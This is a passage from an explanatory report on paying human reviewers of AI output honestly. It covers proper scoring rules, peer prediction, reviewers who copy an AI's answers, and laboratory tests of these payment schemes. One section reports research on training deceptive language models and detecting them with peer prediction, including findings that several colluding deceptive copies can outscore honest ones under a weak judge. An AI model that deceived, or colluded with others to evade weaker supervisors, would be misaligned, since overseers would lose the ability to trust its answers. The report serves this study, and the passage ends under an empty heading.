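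Even people who start out honest can end up giving matching but useless answers. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, study what happens when people's impressions are finer than the answers they can give. In their example, a grader's impression of an essay is the sum of the essay's quality and the grader's random error, both of which average zero. The teacher asks graders to mark an essay "high" whenever their impression exceeds 0.1, and pays them for agreeing.

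If the cutoff for a high mark is 0.1, a grader whose impression is 0.11 should give one. But the grader thinks there is only a 48% chance that another grader's impression exceeds 0.1, so a low mark is more likely to match and the grader gives that instead. Once graders near the cutoff do this, it rises to perhaps 0.13, and those just above the new cutoff have the same reason to mark low. The cutoff keeps rising until nobody gives a high mark. The only equilibrium in which marks still carry information is a cutoff of exactly zero, and a small disturbance is enough to upset it.

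### Subtracting agreement on different outputs

The main repair, which Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed in 2013, uses the fact that reviewers judge many outputs. Ana earns a point if she and Ben give the same answer on the same change. She loses a point if her answer on that change matches Ben's answer on a different one, chosen at random. Her expected score is

chance of agreeing on the same change − chance of agreeing on different changes.

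If Ana and Ben both always answer "no error", they agree 100% of the time on the same change and on different changes, so the score is zero. If only Ana does this and Ben is honest, she agrees with him 83% of the time in both cases, so she still scores zero. Guessing at random also scores zero. Her score is positive only if her answers vary from change to change along with his.

Honest reviewers agree 80.6% of the time on the same change and 71.8% of the time on different changes, so their average score is the difference, 0.088. The subtraction also removes the incentive to hide a problem. When Ana sees one, answering "error" gives her a 43% chance of matching Ben on that change and a 17% chance of matching him on another, for an expected score of 0.26. Answering "no error" gives her chances of 57% and 83%, for an expected score of −0.26.

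Each point has to be worth about $11 to justify $1 of reading. At a base rate of 1%, the honest score falls to 0.0097 and a point has to be worth about $103. The average payment is still about $1 per change, because a reviewer who doesn't read earns nothing. Scoring reviewers against one another therefore avoids most of the waste of paying a Brier score for rare errors, but reviewers would have to accept the risk of losing $103 on a single comparison.

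Giving constant answers is still an equilibrium, since no reviewer can score by being the only one to vary their answers, but it now scores lower than honest answering. Frongillo and colleagues find that under some conditions it also becomes unstable, so a group that starts near it tends to move away. In many cases only one cutoff between "no error" and "error" is a useful equilibrium, and it depends on the reviewers' information rather than the company's choice. If a company wants reviewers to flag every change with more than a 20% chance of error, they may settle on a different cutoff. Frongillo and colleagues propose asking for a finer answer, such as low, medium or high, and converting it to yes or no afterwards.

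These results also assume that reviewers care about their average score. That assumption fails if a company gives a bonus to everyone above some monthly score, because lying may then raise a reviewer's chance of the bonus even though it lowers their average. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the score as the chance of winning a fixed prize. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one. The lottery adds noise, so pay reflects effort less accurately. Splitting the outputs into batches and running a lottery for each recovers some of that accuracy.

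### Estimating and correcting the peers' errors

Peer prediction and agreement scores reward Ana for information about Ben's answers, but the company would rather have the score she would have earned against the truth. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) shows how to estimate that score from other reviewers' reports. The method also works when reviewers flag errors with probabilities, so the company can go back to asking for them.

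For each change, the company picks one of Ana's peers at random and turns that person's flag into a yes-or-no reference by lottery. A flag of 30% becomes "error" with a 30% chance. Suppose such references turn out to be "error" for 55% of flawed changes and 5% of sound ones. If the company knew these rates, it could correct for them. With S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) for Ana's score after a true error and a true clean verdict, m for the reference's miss rate and f for its false alarm rate, the corrected scores are

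score if the reference is "error" = [(1 − f) × S(p, 1) − m × S(p, 0)] / (1 − m − f)

score if the reference is "no error" = [(1 − m) × S(p, 0) − f × S(p, 1)] / (1 − m − f).

For a flag of 30%, the ordinary Brier charge is 0.49 if the change is flawed and 0.09 if it is sound. With m at 45% and f at 5%, the corrected charge is 0.85 when the reference is "error" and 0.05 when it is "no error". If the change is flawed, Ana's average charge is 0.55 × 0.85 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.49. If it is sound, the average is 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.09. These match the charges she would have faced with perfect verdicts, so her honest probability is again her unique best report. However, the correction makes her pay more erratic, since the variance grows with 1/(1 − m − f)².

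The company can find the rates without checking a single change, by counting how often references from three different peers agree. In this example one reference is "error" for 10% of changes, two are both "error" for 3.25%, and all three are "error" for 1.675%. Call these frequencies α, β and γ, and let h be the share of flawed changes for which the reference is "error". Then

h + f = (γ − αβ)/(β − α²) = 0.6

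h × f = (αγ − β²)/(β − α²) = 0.0275.

The two numbers with this sum and product are 0.55 and 0.05, which give a base rate of 10%. The same frequencies would arise if 90% of changes were flawed and reviewers had swapped the meanings of their answers. To tell these cases apart, the company has to know whether more or fewer than half of all changes are flawed, which is usually easy.

With enough reviewers and outputs, a reviewer scores best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do, as long as the others' reports carry some information and each of them uses the same strategy on every output. Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of human forecasts and found that its scores reflected the forecasters' true accuracy better than scores from other methods that don't use verdicts.

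The method assumes that the outputs are similar enough for one set of error rates to describe them all. It also assumes that reviewers' mistakes are independent of one another, given the truth about each change. Liu and colleagues note that if reviewers share some other information they can coordinate on, no method can guarantee honest reports without access to the truth.

### When reviewers ask the same AI

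Reviewers can coordinate on anything they all see. Frongillo and colleagues mention graders who base their marks on the first word of an essay. Suppose Ana and Ben flagged every change whose file name began with a letter from A to M, and half the file names did. Their answers would always match on the same change and would match half the time on different changes. Their score would be 0.5, nearly six times their score from honest reading. They would have to arrange this in advance, but an AI assistant provides a common signal without any such agreement, and crowd workers already use AI for paid tasks.

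Suppose the reviewers paste each change into the AI that wrote it and ask whether the change has a design flaw. The AI answers "error" for 55% of flawed changes and 5% of sound ones, which comes to 10% of all changes. If Ana and Ben both copy its answers, they agree on every change and on 82% of pairs of different changes, so each scores 1 − 0.82 = 0.18, twice the honest score. They would score the same if the AI's answers were unrelated to whether the changes were flawed, provided it still answered "error" 10% of the time. If Ana read the code while Ben copied the AI, she would score only 0.063.

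This is collusion without an agreement, since Ana and Ben may never have met and each may sincerely believe that the AI is a sensible guide. If everyone else reads the code, reading still scores higher than copying the AI, at 0.088 compared with 0.063. But the gap is small, so a point now has to be worth about $40, instead of $11, to cover $1 of reading.

Surrogate scoring does no better. If every reviewer reports the AI's answer as 100% or 0%, a single reference is "error" for 10% of changes, two references are both "error" for 10%, and all three are "error" for 10%. The equations then give a miss rate and a false alarm rate of zero, although the reviewers actually miss 45% of the flawed changes. A reviewer who reported one of those missed flaws would lose money.

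### Comparing reviewers where the AI's answer is the same

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the principal collects its own AI labels and compares reviewers only across outputs with the same label. In the example, the company gets AI labels of "no error" for 900 of the 1,000 changes and "error" for the other 100. Ana earns a point if her answer on a change matches Ben's, and loses a point if it matches his answer on another change with the same AI label.

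Someone who copies the AI gives the same answer throughout a pile and scores zero. Honest reviewers still score above zero because each pile contains both flawed and sound changes. The AI missed 45 flawed changes in the large pile and wrongly suspected 45 sound ones in the small pile, and reviewers who spot these errors will tend to agree about them. Honest reviewers average 0.066 over both piles. This suits the company, which can get the AI's opinion without paying anyone and needs reviewers only for what they add to it.

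The paper's main theorem covers every kind of cheating but needs strong conditions. Once the principal's AI label is known, the label a reviewer could obtain must carry almost no further information about the truth, and two reviewers' labels must be almost unrelated. Copying or guessing then scores less than honesty, and no other strategy can beat honesty by more than a limited margin. That margin is large in practice. With two possible answers, if each condition fails by one percentage point, the margin is 0.28, which is more than honest reviewers in the example would score in total.

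If the conditions fail, a reviewer may score higher by reading the code, asking the AI and combining the two judgments, for instance by answering "error" if either finds a problem. In one of the paper's constructed cases, this raises the score from 0.56 to 0.64. A second result excludes such combinations and covers only reviewers who answer honestly on some outputs and copy the AI or guess on the rest. Honesty then earns the highest score as long as, within the piles, two honest reviewers' answers are more closely correlated than either two AI labels or an AI label and an honest answer.

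Zhang, Pang and colleagues checked these conditions on 3,459 social media comments that workers had marked as hateful, offensive or toxic, and on 10,461 comparisons between AI answers. They labelled both sets three times with each of five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models. The strong conditions failed because labels from the same model remained correlated even after conditioning on another sample from it. The weaker condition held in nearly every case when they conditioned on the model the cheaters used. The exception was GPT-4 on the comparisons, where two sets of its labels had a correlation measure of 0.256, compared with 0.225 for two human experts.

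The researchers then replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters. Up to a fifth of all workers copied an AI, while other cheaters guessed at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. The researchers measured how often an honest worker outscored a cheater. Random scoring would give a rate of 0.5. When cheaters copied GPT-4, conditioning raised this rate from 0.70 to 0.85 on the comparisons, but by only 0.01 or 0.02 on the comment labels. When they copied the three open models, it raised the rate on the comment labels by 0.09 to 0.18. The principal often had to label only half of the outputs to beat the ordinary agreement score.

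The simulated cheaters copied blindly, and the tasks were matters of opinion, where human judgement sets the standard. Zhang, Pang and colleagues warn that if AI labels become much more accurate than people's, agreement among people that the AI's labels don't explain may no longer indicate that they are right, and the method could reward shared human mistakes. They add that finding people who blend their own reading with an AI's may take many checks against the truth.

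### Not knowing which AI

The company knows which AI it is reviewing, but reviewers may consult another. Suppose Ana and Ben both copy a second AI that is as accurate as the first but makes unrelated mistakes. If the company still sorts changes by the first AI's answers, it removes almost none of the reward for copying. Ana and Ben score 0.169, compared with 0.18 without any sorting, while honest readers score 0.066.

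Zhang, Pang and colleagues propose collecting labels from every model the reviewers might plausibly use, computing each reviewer's score once for each model, and paying the reviewer based on the lowest score. A reviewer who copies a model then scores badly on that model, while an honest reviewer should do reasonably well on all of them. This method gave the most reliable results when each simulated cheater picked one of two models and the principal had labels from both. The test didn't cover cheaters who used a model the principal had no labels from.

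The paper argues that the problem would shrink if every reviewer used a different AI, because their answers would disagree and older methods would identify them as outliers. That depends on different models making different mistakes. For two of the paper's five models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, labels on the comparisons had a correlation of 0.20 even after conditioning on another GPT-3.5 sample, compared with about 0.05 for random answers. These figures measure agreement on matters of opinion, so they can't separate shared errors from shared good judgement.

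Tests with known answers can show how often models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers and had different designs. Reviewers who consult a rival company's AI may therefore still miss many of the errors that the system under review misses. The similarity also helps the principal, because labels from one model then remove more of the reward for copying another.

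### Peer prediction among AI models

Researchers have also used peer prediction to score the models themselves. In Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, several models answer the same question, and a separate model called the expert, which can be much weaker, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, before and after seeing another's. The participant whose answer the expert has just seen receives

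log(probability after seeing it) − log(probability before).

An answer earns a high score if it helps the expert predict what the others wrote. If all the models start from the same beliefs, honest answers form an equilibrium that gives every participant at least as high a score as any other equilibrium. A second theorem allows their beliefs to differ, provided the pool is large and varied.

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it again to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, even though it used no correct answers and the expert model had only 135 million parameters. The method detected deception better as the gap between expert and participants widened. Models that judged answers directly did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to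 20 times their size.

The scores are still only a rough guide to any single answer. An honest model outscored a deceptive copy of itself on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pairing of expert and participant. The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject: it was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

The theorems cover a participant that deceives alone while the others stay honest, and Qiu and colleagues say they haven't solved collusion. One test used four copies of the same model and an expert of about the same size. A single deceptive copy scored below the honest ones, but when two or three of the four were deceptive, deception scored higher. With a much smaller expert, honesty usually still scored higher, though the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues suggest that guarantees might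 come from research on computer networks that keep working when some of their machines send false messages.

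## Laboratory tests of scoring rules

The theory so far assumes that people report whatever earns them the most on average. Economists have tested this assumption on students and online workers, usually by telling them the probability of an event, so that any other report must be a misreport or a mistake. A few experiments on debate have also scored or paid judges for stating how sure they were of a disputed answer.

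### Risk aversion and lottery tickets

Under the software company's Brier payment of $5 × (1 − (p − y)²), a flag of 50% earns $3.75 whatever the verdict, which makes it attractive to a reviewer who dislikes risk. Let u(w) be the value this reviewer places on w dollars and u′ the value of one dollar more. With q for the reviewer's belief, the best flag satisfies

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × u′(pay after an error)/u′(pay after a clean verdict).

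If an extra dollar is always worth the same to the reviewer, the last ratio is one and the reviewer reports q. A reviewer who dislikes risk values an extra dollar more when pay is low. When q is below 50%, pay is lower after an error, so the ratio exceeds one and the flag rises above the belief. Suppose the reviewer values money at its square root. A belief of 30% then becomes a flag of 35%, 10% becomes 17%, and 1% becomes 3.6%. The flag reaches the company's 20% threshold at a belief of 13%, so the company pays for rewrites it doesn't need.

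This treats each $5 as if it were all the money the reviewer had. If the same reviewer also counts $1,000 of savings, they would report a belief of 30% as 30.02%. Standard theory therefore predicts almost no shift toward 50% at small stakes, yet people in experiments often report too close to 50%.

The usual remedy is to pay in lottery tickets. The company offers a fixed prize of $5, and the reviewer wins it with probability 1 − (p − y)². A reviewer who believes 30% and says so has a 51% chance of winning after an error and a 91% chance after a clean verdict, or 79% overall. Any other flag lowers the overall chance. Because there is only one prize, this works however much the reviewer dislikes risk, as long as they prefer a higher chance of winning. Healy traces the idea to Savage and earlier work in the lecture notes *ExpEcon Methods*, and the name "binarized scoring rule" to Hossain and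 Okui in 2013.

The company can run the lottery without showing anyone a formula. It draws two random numbers between 0 and 100. The reviewer wins if the flag is above the smaller number after an error, or below the larger number after a clean verdict. In each case, the chance of winning is exactly what the rule requires.

Hossain and Okui found that people reported more accurately under the lottery version than under the ordinary Brier payment. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) obtained the same result in *Replication*, where each participant saw only one of the two rules. But the lottery version still requires people to combine their own uncertainty about the event with the known odds of the lottery. For example, a reviewer has to treat a 30% chance of getting a ticket with a 51% chance of winning, and a 70% chance of getting one with a 91% chance, as a single ticket with a 79% chance of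 winning.

### Telling people how the payment works

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the lottery version on students in Pittsburgh. A computer chose a red or a blue urn, and the screen showed the chance that it had chosen red, for example three in ten. Participants first reported how likely red was, which only required repeating the number on the screen. They then saw two balls drawn from the urn and guessed again after each. They did this ten times, and each guess that counted towards payment had a prize of $8.

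All participants read that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. The groups differed in what else they learned about the payment. One group saw the chances of winning under each urn as they moved a slider, and another didn't see them. A third saw the same chances as the first and had a calculator that combined them into one. A fourth read a short description of the random draws but saw no numbers. Each group had about 60 people. The table shows how often the first guess differed from the chance on the screen.

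| What participants knew about the payment | All chances | Chance of 50% | Other chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full numbers | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Full numbers and a calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| Short description only | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| No details | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

Seeing the incentives nearly doubled the rate of false reports. Most of the additional false reports moved towards 50%, and the average false report was off by about 17 percentage points. A fifth group started without numbers but learned after each round the chance of winning that its guesses had earned. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

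The numbers on the screen may explain why. When the chance of red is 80%, reporting 70% lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. Losing five points to gain 15 looks like a good trade to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely. One participant wrote that leaving both chances of winning at 75% "was my best chance of making the most money in the experiment", but honest reports would have earned more on average.

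Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the result. The lottery version should make it irrelevant, and participants' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict who misreported. Danz and colleagues also had 162 people choose among the lottery pairs without being asked about their beliefs. When the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting, about half chose a pair closer to the middle than the best one. In an online version with the ordinary Brier payment, showing the incentives also increased false reports, from 25.6% to 39.2% when the chance was not 50%.

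Details of the incentives also affected beliefs that participants had to form themselves. In another experiment, 142 students did sums and estimated their chance of coming first in a group of four. When students weren't told the payment details, men put their chance 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well. When they were told, the gap was four points and no longer statistically significant. If payment details had the same effect at the software company, they would hide disagreement between a worried reviewer and a confident one.

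Danz and colleagues describe the pull toward 50% as a weighted average of the true chance and 50%. The weight on 50% is about 0.29 when the true chance is 20% or 80%, so on average people report a 20% chance as about 29%. If the same weight applied at a belief of 10%, the average flag would be about 22% and the company would send the change back. But nobody in the experiment had to report a known chance of 10%, or of 1%, which is the level that matters when errors are rare.

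The stakes were also tiny. Misreporting by ten points lowered the chance of winning $8 by one percentage point, which was worth 8 cents if the guess counted towards payment. Only two guesses in thirty counted, so the average loss was about half a cent per guess. A reviewer who misreports by ten points on all 1,000 changes in a week would lose $50 if the engineers tested them all, and might learn to stop.

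### Replications and a reply

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalysed the original data, without adding new participants, and confirmed the pull towards 50%. *Replication* (Lehmann, 2025) registered a new run of the experiment, carried out in October 2025, that also collects data on other explanations for the bias.

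The main challenge comes from Healy and Kagel's slides, *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*. They suspected that many apparent lies were mistakes, so they had people answer both alone and in pairs who discussed their answers in a chat window. The transcripts showed what the pairs believed and whether they were trying to game the payment.

On easy questions, Healy and Kagel found far fewer false reports than Danz and colleagues. When 12 of 20 balls in a jar were red, 96.6% of individuals paid under the lottery version correctly reported 60%, compared with 92.1% of those who saw no payment details. For a fair coin, 84.8% and 93.7% answered correctly. Of the 61 pairs paid under the lottery version, eight gave at least one answer that differed from a belief they had stated in the chat. Most wrong answers came on harder questions and reflected confusion. For example, about 95% of pairs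 gave the wrong probability after seeing two balls drawn from an urn, and every pair without payment details got it wrong too.

However, the answers to these two easy questions were 60% and 50%, so a pull towards the middle could hardly change them. Healy and Kagel also ran an online version closer to the Pittsburgh experiment, with about 100 people in each of five groups, and concluded that the result depends on the screen design. They suspect that the Pittsburgh result came from the slider, which made exact answers harder to enter, and from the payment figures that changed as people moved it.

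The slider alone can't explain the Pittsburgh result, because the group without payment details used it too. Imprecise clicking doesn't fully explain it either, because even when Danz and colleagues ignored errors of up to five points, 40.6% of reports on chances other than 50% were still false in the group with full numbers. The fifth group also became less accurate, even though it saw its chances of winning only after each round, so any distraction from the moving figures probably wasn't the only cause.

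Healy and Kagel's most revealing test used the linear score, which is improper, to set people's chance of winning. Under this score, a person who believes 60% should report 100%, which raises the chance of winning from 52% to 60%. Yet 89.8% of individuals and all 30 pairs reported 60% for the jar. People seem either reluctant to lie about a simple fact or inattentive to the incentives. Honest reports in a laboratory are therefore weak evidence that the scoring rule caused the honesty. They also don't show how a reviewer would behave after months of learning which reports earn the most.

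It isn't clear that paying for accuracy helps on tasks like these. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the lottery version and a related method with asking people what they believe. According to the summary of their study in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the methods' theoretical advantages did not always produce better data. Earlier comparisons of the ordinary Brier payment with no payment had mixed results. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review a wider set of tests and conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

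The two groups of researchers recommend different repairs, and Healy and Kagel's is a price list. On each of 100 rows, a reviewer chooses between winning the prize if the verdict is an error and winning it with a stated probability, which rises from 1% on the first row to 100% on the last. A reviewer who believes the chance of an error is 30% switches from the first option to the second at about row 30. The company pays out on one row chosen at random. To report honestly, reviewers only have to pick the option they prefer on each row, and they don't need to combine probabilities. The incentives are weaker, however, because a given misreport reduces expected winnings by half as much as under the lottery version. Healy and Kagel would explain the payment in the instructions and keep its details off the screen where people answer.

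Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less detail and increasing the difference in pay. If a decision depends on whether a belief exceeds 30%, they would ask only whether it does. This is the same kind of yes-or-no payment that prevents arbitrage among reviewers, and it also suits only a company whose threshold stays fixed.

### Judges on a leaderboard

Reviewers of AI output have to work out the answer from evidence, often supplied by someone with an interest in the outcome. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest existing test of a proper score under these conditions. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a short story they could not read. In debates, two experts who had the story argued for opposite answers and could quote short passages. In consultancy, a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong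 half the time. The experts were people in some sessions and GPT-4 in others.

After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and either stopped or asked for another round. The final score was

log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds.

A judge's score is the logarithmic score minus a penalty of 0.05 for each round. A judge should therefore continue only if they expect another round to raise the logarithmic score by more than 0.05. An on-screen chart showed the score that the judge's current probabilities would earn if either answer proved correct. The researchers asked judges to maximise their average score and ranked them by it on a leaderboard, but paid them by the hour regardless of score.

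| Setting | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Calibration error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| One human expert | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| Debate between AI models | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| One AI expert | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, with judgments sorted into groups ten points wide. A judge who stopped immediately with 50% on each answer would have scored −1. The average judge did worse than that in every setting except debate between people.

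Judges in all four settings were overconfident when they stated more than 90% confidence. In debates between people, they were right 88% of the time when they claimed at least 95% confidence. Someone who is right 88% of the time loses about 0.05 points on average by stating 95% instead of 88%, roughly the penalty for one extra round. Stating 99% loses 0.28 points, more than the penalty for five rounds. Judges could see the possible scores but still did not avoid these losses.

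Some of the differences in calibration error may be due to chance. Small groups of judgments produce gaps between confidence and accuracy even when judges are perfectly calibrated. If 76 sessions fall evenly into five groups and the true accuracy in a group is 80%, the expected gap from chance is about eight points. With 154 sessions, it is about six. Only 19 people took part, six of them from the research team, and the four settings ran at partly different times with partly different people.

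The experiment doesn't show how much the score helped, because every judge worked under it. It also can't separate dishonest reports from badly calibrated beliefs, because the judges' private beliefs are unknown. The urn experiments avoid that problem by making the honest answer obvious. Errors in those experiments moved towards 50%, while these judges erred towards certainty. A persuasive expert could have made the judges actually believe their answers too strongly, an effect that later debate experiments examine.

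### Competing for rank

The leaderboard could have pushed reports towards certainty too. A strictly proper score makes honest reporting the best strategy for people who want to maximise their average score, but someone who wants to come first also has to consider what everyone else reports.

Suppose ten reviewers all believe that a change has a 30% chance of being faulty, and the company gives a prize to the one with the lowest Brier charge, with ties broken at random. If everyone is honest, each has a 10% chance of winning. Honest reporting is not stable, because a reviewer who reports 29% instead beats all the others whenever the change is clean, which is 70% of the time. The others have the same reason to go lower, so the reported probabilities fall towards zero. Once nine reviewers report zero, the tenth does better by reporting 1%, which wins whenever the change is faulty.

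A leaderboard that averages many judgments weakens this effect because skill matters more relative to luck, but the effect returns near the end of a contest. Suppose Ana trails Ben by 0.2 in total Brier charges with one change left, and both believe it has a 30% chance of being faulty. If both report honestly, Ana stays behind. If she reports 47% while Ben reports 30%, she overtakes him if the change is faulty, so she has a 30% chance of finishing first. Ben would like to copy whatever she reports to keep his lead.

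Some forecasters choose their predictions to improve their rank. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict the results of the American college basketball tournament, described modelling his rivals' likely entries and choosing his own to improve his chance of winning. The leaderboard in the debate experiment therefore weakens the guarantee of honesty, but its presence doesn't show that any judge misreported. The judges had only prestige at stake, and the researchers had asked them to maximise their average. A company that pays a bonus to its best reviewer of the month would give its reviewers a much stronger reason to misreport.

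### Paying judges to abstain

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, used a coarser scale and paid judges real money for accuracy. Judges moved a slider to one of seven positions, with three levels of confidence for each of the two answers and a middle position for abstaining. The first payment table led to more confident answers than the researchers wanted, so they introduced a second that made abstaining more attractive.

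Let q be the probability a judge assigns to their preferred answer being right. Under the first table, being slightly confident earns 30 cents if the answer is right and loses 5 cents if it is wrong, so the expected bonus is 0.30q − 0.05(1 − q), or 0.35q − 0.05 dollars. Abstaining always earns 15 cents, so it pays best when q is below 0.20/0.35, or about 57%. The same comparison for the other positions gives the following ranges.

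| Answer | First table: right / wrong | Best for beliefs of | Second table: right / wrong | Best for beliefs of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 15¢ / 15¢ | Below 57% | 20¢ / 20¢ | Below 71% |
| Slightly confident | 30¢ / −5¢ | 57% to 62.5% | 35¢ / −17¢ | 71% to 76% |
| Moderately confident | 45¢ / −30¢ | 62.5% to 67% | 40¢ / −33¢ | 76% to 81% |
| Completely confident | 60¢ / −60¢ | Above 67% | 45¢ / −55¢ | Above 81% |

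Parrish and colleagues give the cutoffs for abstaining as 60% and 75% because they compared expected bonuses only at steps of five percentage points. Each table is proper but not strictly proper, because it only sorts beliefs into ranges.

Judges abstained more often after the change. When they saw arguments for both answers, abstentions rose from 6.8% to 26.1% of first judgments, while wrong answers fell from 20.4% to 13.3% and correct ones from 72.8% to 60.6%. In theory, the change should move a judgment to abstention when the judge's confidence in the answer is between 57% and 71%. The published figures allow a rough check. Averaged over first and second judgments, with and without arguments, correct answers fell by 9.8 percentage points and wrong ones by 5.4. So about 64% of the lost answers would have been right, which is in the middle of the predicted range.

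The improvement may be due as much to what the researchers told the judges as to the payments. In a survey after a pilot round, several judges said they avoided abstaining because they didn't want to seem indecisive or thought their job was to pick an answer. When the researchers introduced the second table, they also told judges that knowing when to abstain was an important part of the task and that they would not lose future work for abstaining often. A freelancer who fears losing the next job has an incentive outside the scoring rule that a few cents can't offset.

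### Peer prediction with real players

All these payments depend on a known outcome. Xi Alice Gao, Andrew Mao, Yiling Chen and Ryan Adams tested what happens without one in *Trick or Treat* (2014), the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. Paid workers played a game repeatedly in groups. In each round, each player privately saw one of two kinds of candy and reported which it was. Each player's payment depended on how their report compared with other players' reports, and honest reporting was one equilibrium.

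Gao and colleagues used a statistical model to infer each player's strategy from a series of reports, and found that groups coordinated on equilibria in which the reports carried no information. Players did not settle on honest reporting even when the payments made some of these equilibria less profitable or removed them. Most players were consistently honest in a comparison group that received a fixed payment whatever they reported.

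Ana and Ben face a similar choice under the simplest peer prediction payment, which pays them more for always answering "no error" than for reviewing honestly. The experiment suggests that real people can find such an arrangement within a single session, and reviewers who work together for months have far more time to find it. The company can learn less from it about payments that subtract agreement on different outputs, because constant answers score zero under those payments.

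The success of the fixed payment also depends on the task. Looking at a piece of candy takes no effort, so players had nothing to gain by skipping it, and reporting it truthfully was as easy as lying. A reviewer on a fixed wage, however, can save an hour by not reading the code.

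## Trials of bonuses for people who check AI output

Companies often add an accuracy bonus to give reviewers on a fixed wage a reason to read the code. Several recent experiments offered such bonuses to people who were checking an AI's answers or deciding whether to use them. These bonuses paid for right answers rather than honest probability estimates, so the results are more relevant to effort than to calibration.

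### When accepting the AI's answer pays

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, explain why someone who knows exactly how reliable an AI is may still accept its answers too often. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or works out their own. A right answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working it out takes effort worth λ. Let A be the chance that the AI is right and H the chance that the person would be right. Accepting brings Aγ − (1 − A)β on average, and working it out brings Hγ − (1 − H)β − λ. Accepting therefore pays at least as well whenever

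A ≥ H − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose a right answer earns 6p, a wrong one costs nothing, and the effort is worth 1p. The last term is then 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. Someone who would be right 80% of the time does best to accept any AI answer that is at least 63% likely to be right. If a right answer earned 60p, the threshold would rise to about 78%.

Some allowance for effort is reasonable, but a reviewer usually has much less at stake than the principal. If a wrong answer costs the software company $1,000 and reading costs $1, the company would want an allowance of only a tenth of a percentage point.

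Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus θ for right answers that people work out themselves. The condition for accepting becomes

A ≥ H + (θH − λ)/(γ + β),

and the distortion disappears when θ = λ/H, which is 1.25p in the example. A larger bonus makes people reject AI answers that are better than their own.

To test this, the researchers randomly assigned 180 online workers to three groups of 60. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. The screen showed the AI's label and a rough level of confidence. Participants could accept the label or click through to a screen without it and choose a category themselves. The researchers picked ten photographs on which people and the AI did about equally well, ten on which the AI did better and ten on which people did better. In every group, participants could earn at most £1.80 from their answers.

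| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for any right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra for a right answer after clicking through | None | 3p | 6p, only when the AI's confidence was low |
| Accepted the AI's label | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Clicked through, then gave the AI's label | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people do better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

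Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's label, but the fixed bonus was easy to game. A correct label earned 3p if the participant accepted it and 6p if they clicked through and chose the same label from the list. Some of these matches must be honest, because anyone who correctly labels a photograph that the AI also got right will choose the AI's label. But participants wrote that they clicked through to collect the bonus even when they agreed with the AI. The targeted bonus limited this by paying extra only where a second opinion was likely to be useful. People in that group accepted 10% of labels when a bonus was available and 45% when it wasn't.

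The evidence that the targeted bonus improved accuracy is weaker than the published tests suggest. Holstein and colleagues report the one-point overall gain as highly significant, but they put it at 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, its standard error is about two points, so it could easily be due to chance. The tests appear to count the weights given to participants as additional participants. The seven-point gain on photographs where people do better than the AI is more promising, but its standard error is between five and six points. The fall in acceptance is much too large to be due to chance.

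Paying a fixed sum for each right answer is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) gives the general result that if people choose the best action for their beliefs, the payoff from any decision is a proper score of those beliefs. As with yes-or-no flags, someone who is 55% sure of a label gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure. The extra money for clicking through rewards how someone reaches an answer, but the researchers can observe only the click.

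### Prizes for accuracy

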